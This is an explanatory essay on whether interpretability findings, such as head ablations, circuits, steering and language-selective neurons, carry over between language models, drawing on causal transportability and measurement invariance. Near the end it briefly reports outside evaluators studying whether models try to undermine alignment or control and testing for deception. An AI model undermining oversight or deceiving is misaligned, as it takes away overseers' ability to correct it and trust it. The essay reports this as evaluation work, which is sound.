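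Function-vector heads again mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance in all three models. But removing a large share of the induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one. Both also did better than the ordinary model on school mathematics problems when the prompt included solved examples. With eight examples, the grown model led by about 7 percentage points.

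It would be easy to conclude that induction heads explain the lead. On any test where the grown model starts ahead, a higher removal cost must narrow its lead, because

lead after removal = lead before − (cost to the grown model − cost to the ordinary model)

But this would also be true of a component that every model needs and that works equally well in all of them. The three architectures differ in many other ways too. To test whether induction heads account for the lead, Kapl and colleagues would have to weaken the heads in the grown model until they are only as strong as those in the ordinary one, rather than removing them from both, and see whether the lead disappears.

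## Whether a causal finding in one model holds in others

If removing a certain attention head from model A lowers its accuracy by 20 percentage points, the same may not be true of model B. To know whether it is, a researcher has to find the corresponding head in B and have a reason to expect that removing it would do the same damage. Finding the head isn't enough to predict the damage. In Saldaña Ulloa's comparison, removing similar induction heads did much more damage in some models than in others.

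### Carrying an effect to a new setting

Medical researchers face the same problem when they run a trial in one city and want to know what the treatment would do in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that methodologists had mostly listed what can go wrong with such generalizations and had seldom stated the assumptions that would justify them. They call a causal effect transportable if, under stated assumptions about how two populations differ, researchers can calculate it for the new population using experiments in the old one and only observations in the new one.

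In their example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall effect may be different there. If the effect at any given age is the same in both cities, researchers only need to reweight the results:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group. P refers to Los Angeles and P* to New York. The first term on the right comes from the trial, and the second is the share of New Yorkers in each age group.

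The same formula works for prompts. Suppose that removing the head costs model A 30 points on short prompts and 10 on long ones. Half of A's test prompts are short, so the average is 20. Model B's test has 20% short prompts and 80% long ones. If removing the corresponding head has the same effect in B at each length, the average effect will be

0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14

The calculation corrects only for the mix of prompts. The drops of 30 and 10 points come from model A and could be wrong for B. For example, B might have a second head that takes over when the first is missing. Removing the first might then lower B's score by 5 points on short prompts and not at all on long ones, for an average drop of 1 point instead of 14. Observing B with the first head intact won't reveal this, because the backup makes no difference while the first head is working, and A and B could have identical scores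 on both kinds of prompt.

Reweighting can also produce a wrong estimate when the mechanism is the same. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the Los Angeles trial recorded people's language skills instead of their ages. Language skills don't affect how people respond to the treatment, but they correlate with age, which does. If both cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn the language sooner, the average effect is the same in both cities, and reweighting by language skills would introduce an error.

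Prompt length could mislead in the same way. Suppose the effect of removing the head actually depends on the distance between the subject and the verb, and removing it lowers the score by 35 points when they are close together and by 5 when they are far apart. They are close in five sixths of A's short prompts and one sixth of its long ones, which produces the averages of 30 and 10. But in B's test, the long prompts are short ones with a paragraph of instructions in front, so the subject and verb are close in five sixths of the prompts at either length, and the average effect is always 30 points.

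| Situation in model B | Effect on short prompts | Effect on long prompts | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same effects at each length as in A | 30 | 10 | 14 |
| A second head takes over | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Long prompts are short ones with instructions added | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal matter, because the same statistics can require different formulas depending on where the difference between two populations comes from. Researchers state their assumptions about this in a diagram of causes and effects, where they mark every variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. If only prompt length is marked, reweighting is correct. If the later layers might use the head's output differently, the answer is marked too, and the effects measured in A no longer determine those in B. If every variable is marked, researchers have to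 redo the whole study in B.

If two networks were trained separately, a cautious researcher would begin by marking nearly every mechanism as possibly different. Leaving mechanisms unmarked is easier to justify when the models share an ancestor. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning often strengthens a model's existing mechanisms instead of replacing them.

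Even within one model, it can be hard to tell which prompts belong together. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits using different versions of the same task, such as working out that John gave the drink to Mary, and tested whether a circuit found with one version could also account for the model's behaviour on another. In 43 of the 136 pairs of versions, each circuit worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. An average over "the task" can therefore combine prompts that the model handles in different ways, and the formula would need a separate term for each way.

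The overlap between two circuits was a poor predictor of whether they would transfer. On a scale where identical circuits score 1, the median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both.

Joshi and colleagues suggest using transportability to explain why edits to language models often fail. An edit changes a model's weights to replace one fact with another, but the model may still give the old fact when someone rewords the question. They propose research on whether the conditions for transport could be used to predict, before making an edit, which prompts it will work on.

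### Five ways for components to correspond

All of this assumes the researcher has already found the right head in model B. Trott borrows an approach to this problem from neuroscience. No two animals have identical brains, but researchers still sort cells into types by their gene expression, function, timing of activity and connections to other cells. Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence for the components of language models.

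| Correspondence | What the two components have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | They do the same job | Both copy a name from earlier in the text |
| Position | They are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | Both are halfway through the network |
| Development | They appear at the same point in training | Both form after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relations | They interact with other components in the same way | Both use the output of a head that attends to the previous token |
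| Configuration | Their weights or activations have a similar geometry | Both occupy the same region of the space of possible weights |

According to Trott, only a match in function is strictly necessary for saying that two components do the same thing. Other kinds of evidence make the match more convincing, and a mismatch can be informative if it accompanies another difference between the models.

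Induction heads correspond well across models by these standards. They appear in models of many sizes, at similar points in training and at similar relative depths. They also have the same relation to heads that attend to the previous token, but that relation is part of the definition of an induction circuit, so it isn't further evidence. Trott thinks the best candidates for generalization are components whose function follows from the training task. Induction heads fit this description because any model that predicts text benefits from using what followed a word the last time it appeared. A set of units for theory of mind is a less promising candidate, since the concept comes from human psychology.

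To test the idea on an easy case, Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. With nine seeds for each size, this made 36 training runs, and Trott examined 16 checkpoints from each. The models read sentences from ten English stories. For each head h, Trott calculated the average attention from each token to the one before it:

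R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ_i A_h(i, i − 1)

A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of attention the head gives to token i − 1 when processing token i. The sum runs from the second token of the sentence to the last, token n.

Trott then followed the highest score in each model through training. It began to rise sharply after about 1,000 steps in all four sizes, and slightly earlier in the larger ones. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same size and 0.95 between two different sizes. The position of the heads varied much more. In the smallest model, they tended to form in the third layer with some seeds and in the fourth with others, and across sizes they showed little consistency beyond some tendency to peak in the middle layers.

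The correlations are weaker evidence for a shared schedule than they appear. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 of the 143,000 steps, when most of the scores were still low. Suppose one head scores 0.1 up to step 512, 0.5 at step 1,000 and 0.8 at the last four checkpoints, while another is still at 0.1 at step 1,000 but also reaches 0.8 afterwards. Their curves correlate at 0.95, even though the first head is more than halfway through its rise before the second has started. A single curve fitted to all the runs puts the onset between steps 512 and 2,000, which is better evidence for a shared schedule.

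Trott chose models that differ as little as possible, reasoning that if components don't correspond across these models, they are unlikely to correspond across any others. The study therefore can't establish how well components would match across models from different developers. Curves for different sizes agreed more closely when both models were larger. This is mildly encouraging for work on large models, but the largest model in the study was tiny by current standards.

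Trott also measured where the heads attend, not what happens when they are removed, and acknowledges that this leaves their function open. As with Timkey and Linzen's heads in GPT-2, attention may suggest more influence than a head has. Trott's results therefore concern whether a component can be found in another model, and provide no evidence that its effect there is the same.

### The same attribute in different people

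Psychologists have had a similar argument about when a factor found in Hank's scores over time represents the same attribute as a factor found in Jane's. John Nesselroade and colleagues proposed letting each test load differently in each person, and treating two factors as the same if they had the same correlations with the person's other factors. This is close to Trott's correspondence by relations.

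Borsboom and Dolan (2007), in *Theoretical Equivalence, Measurement Invariance, and the Idiographic Filter*, reply that an attribute can be the same in two people but relate differently to other variables. Adults slowly get shorter, so height and weight are negatively correlated over time in someone who steadily gains weight and positively correlated in someone who steadily loses it. A tape measure still measures height in both people. They add that alcohol makes one of them more sociable and the other less.

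They think researchers need measurement invariance instead. In symbols, this is

f(Y | X = x, I = i) = f(Y | X = x)

where Y is a test score, X is the position on the factor and I is the person. Once we know someone's position on the factor, knowing who it is should tell us nothing more about the score. In a factor model, each test must have the same loading, the same expected score at the factor's zero point and the same amount of leftover variation in every person.

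Without invariance, we can't assume that a 10-point rise in Hank's score over time is the same kind of difference as a 10-point gap between Hank and Jane. Borsboom and Dolan add that the comparison also requires keeping people's average levels in the model. Nesselroade's method subtracts each person's average, so it removes the differences between Hank and Jane that the researcher wants to explain.

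If a language model gains 10 points during training and a rival is 10 points ahead of it, a researcher who wants to attribute both differences to one capability would have to show that every benchmark relates to that capability in the same way in both models and at every checkpoint. The relation seems unlikely to stay the same for benchmarks that are too hard for a model until late in training.

The argument also applies to components. Two heads could carry the same information even if one is essential in its model and the other has a backup, just as height is the same attribute in someone gaining weight and someone losing it. Something like invariance would be a better test of whether the heads match. When the subject changes from singular to plural, the output of both heads should change in the corresponding way. Heads that pass this test could still have different effects, because the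 effects also depend on what later layers do with the output.

### Learning the match

Shao, Cohen and colleagues don't define what makes two components correspond. They train a program to find out. They start with a score for how important each component of a small model is for some task, where a component is an attention head or a whole MLP layer. A matrix of learned weights, W, then converts these scores into predictions for a larger model:

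predicted scores = (small model's scores) × W

To learn W, they repeatedly intervene on the larger model. Components with high predicted scores keep most of their normal activations, and the others get activations closer to those from a corrupted prompt. The program adjusts W so that the larger model's answers stay as close to normal as possible, with a penalty for keeping too many components.

The main experiment used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 528 components to predict which components matter in one with 3 billion parameters and 700 components. In the hardest version, the researchers learned a matrix, W, from five tasks and used it to predict the important components for a sixth. They measured how much of the larger model's performance remained as they kept more or fewer of the top components. On this measure, the predictions averaged 0.44 across the six tasks, compared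 with 0.25 for a random matrix and 0.38 for scoring the larger model's components directly.

The direct method sometimes did badly, so beating it is less impressive than it seems. On addition problems it scored 0.26, hardly better than the random matrix. Still, scrambling the small model's scores or the columns of W removed most of the advantage, so the small model did provide useful information about which parts of the larger one matter. The predictions were worse when the two models differed more in size, and much worse for Qwen models.

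The researchers needed many experiments inside the larger model to learn W, so this isn't transport in Pearl and Bareinboim's sense. It could save work on a new task, but only for someone who already has access to the larger model's activations.

### Seventeen models from five families

The most direct way to test whether an effect holds in other models is to repeat the experiment in many of them. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) did this for four claims about the internals of language models, using 17 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Phi, Mistral and Gemma families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. This is a much broader sample than in the ablation studies that found a similar pattern of damage in six models or compared the profiles of three.

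One claim was that some neurons are specific to one language. Wu and colleagues used 32 sentences in Chinese and 32 in English to estimate how much each neuron affects the model's predictions in each language. They set the most Chinese-selective neurons to zero and measured the damage on 12 other sentences in each language. They then did the same with the most English-selective neurons.

Removing the Chinese-selective neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English-selective neurons harmed English significantly more in only five. This difference between the languages depends on how the neurons are chosen. When the researchers instead chose neurons by how much more active they were in one language, the effect was significant in seven of nine models for each language. It is therefore safer to conclude only that most models have some neurons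 that matter more for one language than for another.

If the 17 models were independent draws from a larger population, 17 successes out of 17 would let us say with 95% confidence that the effect holds in at least 84% of that population. But models in the same family share much of their design and training data. If we count each family as one observation, we have five successes out of five, and the figure falls to 55%. Neither figure applies to models outside the population, which may include the closed ones.

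The direction of the effect carried over between models much better than its size. Prediction error rose more for Chinese in both models, but the difference between languages was 1.0 in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and 9.8 in a Llama model with 8 billion. These numbers may partly reflect how sensitive each model is to having neurons set to zero, the practice that Hanna and colleagues criticized. Wu and colleagues suggest replacing activations with averages as a further check.

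Their steering experiment shows that even "the same intervention" can be hard to define. They added a direction for a concept such as Paris to a model's activations and measured whether words connected with Paris became more probable than words connected with Tokyo. When they used the same coefficient in every model, the effect seemed to grow steadily with model size across five Qwen models. But the sizes of the activations and the raw directions vary between models, so the same coefficient changed the activations by between 12% and 27% of their length.

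They therefore set the strength relative to the activation:

h′ = h + c‖h‖d

Wu and colleagues steered each model by adding c‖h‖d to the activation h, where ‖h‖ is the length of h, d is the direction scaled to a length of 1, and c is the chosen fraction. They also picked the layer and the strength using some concepts and tested them on others. Steering then worked at every model size, with no clear trend. The effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so a moderate increase is still possible. They warn that equal fractions may not be equal doses in practice, since two models can respond differently to the same relative change.

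The table includes the two remaining claims tested. One was that a probe can recover the latitude and longitude of cities from a model's activations. The other was about neurons that respond to numbers, whose activation may peak at a middle value or rise or fall steadily as the number increases.

| Claim | Kind of evidence | Result across models |
|---|---|---|
| Activations contain the location of cities | Association | Held in all 17 |
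| Adding a concept's direction promotes related words | Intervention | Held at every size, but the apparent growth with size depended on the method |
| Removing Chinese-selective neurons harms Chinese more | Intervention | Held in all 17, but in 7 of 9 with another way of choosing neurons |
| Removing English-selective neurons harms English more | Intervention | Held in 5 of 17, but in 7 of 9 with another way of choosing neurons |
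| Leading number neurons respond most to a middle value | Association | Common in Llama, Phi and Mistral, rare in Qwen, and absent everywhere with another way of choosing neurons |

The most consistent result, the map of cities, is only an association. Wu and colleagues point out that finding it didn't require them to choose individual neurons or the strength of an intervention, so there were fewer ways for the method to affect the result. Interventions give better evidence about causes but involve more choices, and two studies have to make those choices in comparable ways before anyone can tell whether their models differ.

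### Studying each model afresh

Trott considers two versions of the objection that researchers don't need correspondence and transport because they could repeat the experiment in each new model.

One objection is that interpretability researchers may only want to understand particular models. Trott answers that most of them do want general findings, and that their work would be far more manageable if the same circuits appeared in every model. Otherwise, according to earlier work that Trott quotes, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

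The other objection is that automated tools may soon find the circuits in any new model quickly, so nobody will need to guess whether a finding in one model holds in another. Trott replies that a theory of generalization would still be worth having, because it would explain what makes two models alike and give researchers a vocabulary for describing the large amount of data that such tools would produce.

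These replies explain why generalization is scientifically interesting, but the second objection is right in practice. Someone who has model B's weights and wants to know what a head does in B should remove it and measure what changes. The result doesn't depend on any assumption about how A and B are related. Prior findings still help in deciding where to look, which is how Shao, Cohen and colleagues use them. They matter most when researchers can't run the experiment, either because the model doesn't exist yet or because its developer won't release the weights.

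Trott's critics might also say that the necessary data don't exist, since few developers release extra seeds or checkpoints. Trott agrees and adds that the available models aren't a representative sample of possible ones, because companies and researchers build them for their own purposes. The question could still be important despite these difficulties.

### From small open models to the strongest closed ones

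Anyone can download an open-weight model and alter its components. With a closed model, outsiders can usually only send prompts and read the answers. This is the situation that Pearl and Bareinboim's theory describes, with experiments in one population and only observations in the other. (Outsiders can still run experiments on the prompt, but not on what happens inside.)

The best open models trail the best publicly available closed models by a few months on test scores. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long before each open model a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index of many benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. In September,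 Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) had estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that open models can complete. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the strongest existing models could be longer.

Kimi matched Claude Fable 5.1's score on one index with a lag of 93 days. Models with equal scores can still work differently, and the developers used different designs and training data. Outsiders can examine Kimi's internals, but what they find is evidence about Claude only to the extent that the two models share the relevant mechanism.

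Researchers mostly don't study models like Kimi. According to Shao, Cohen and colleagues, most work on circuits involves models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, although one study recovered a circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model. The gap between the models researchers usually study and the best open models is therefore much wider than the gap between the best open and closed models. Researchers with enough computing power could narrow the first gap by repeating their experiments on the largest open models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review of the field, reports that some circuits recur across models but many are specific to one model or task. It lists when interventions carry over to the most advanced systems as an unsolved question.

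A closed model's developer can run any of these experiments, and a few outsiders now have partial access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations would evaluate its models from inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

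Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the company's pilot programme appears much more restrictive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he welcomed the choice of organisations. The programme's stated purpose is to check alignment, safeguards and monitoring. A project to explain why a model scores well on capability tests would instead need permission to alter the model's activations and rescore it on many benchmarks.

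Outsiders who don't have permission to examine a closed model's internals can still test predictions about its behaviour. Suppose that an attention head carries the subject's grammatical number in every open model, and that all these models make more agreement errors when several nouns come between the subject and the verb. If a closed model makes no more errors on those sentences than on others, it probably handles agreement differently. If it makes the same errors, it might have the same mechanism, or a different one with the same weakness. The developer could tell which by looking for a corresponding head and removing it.
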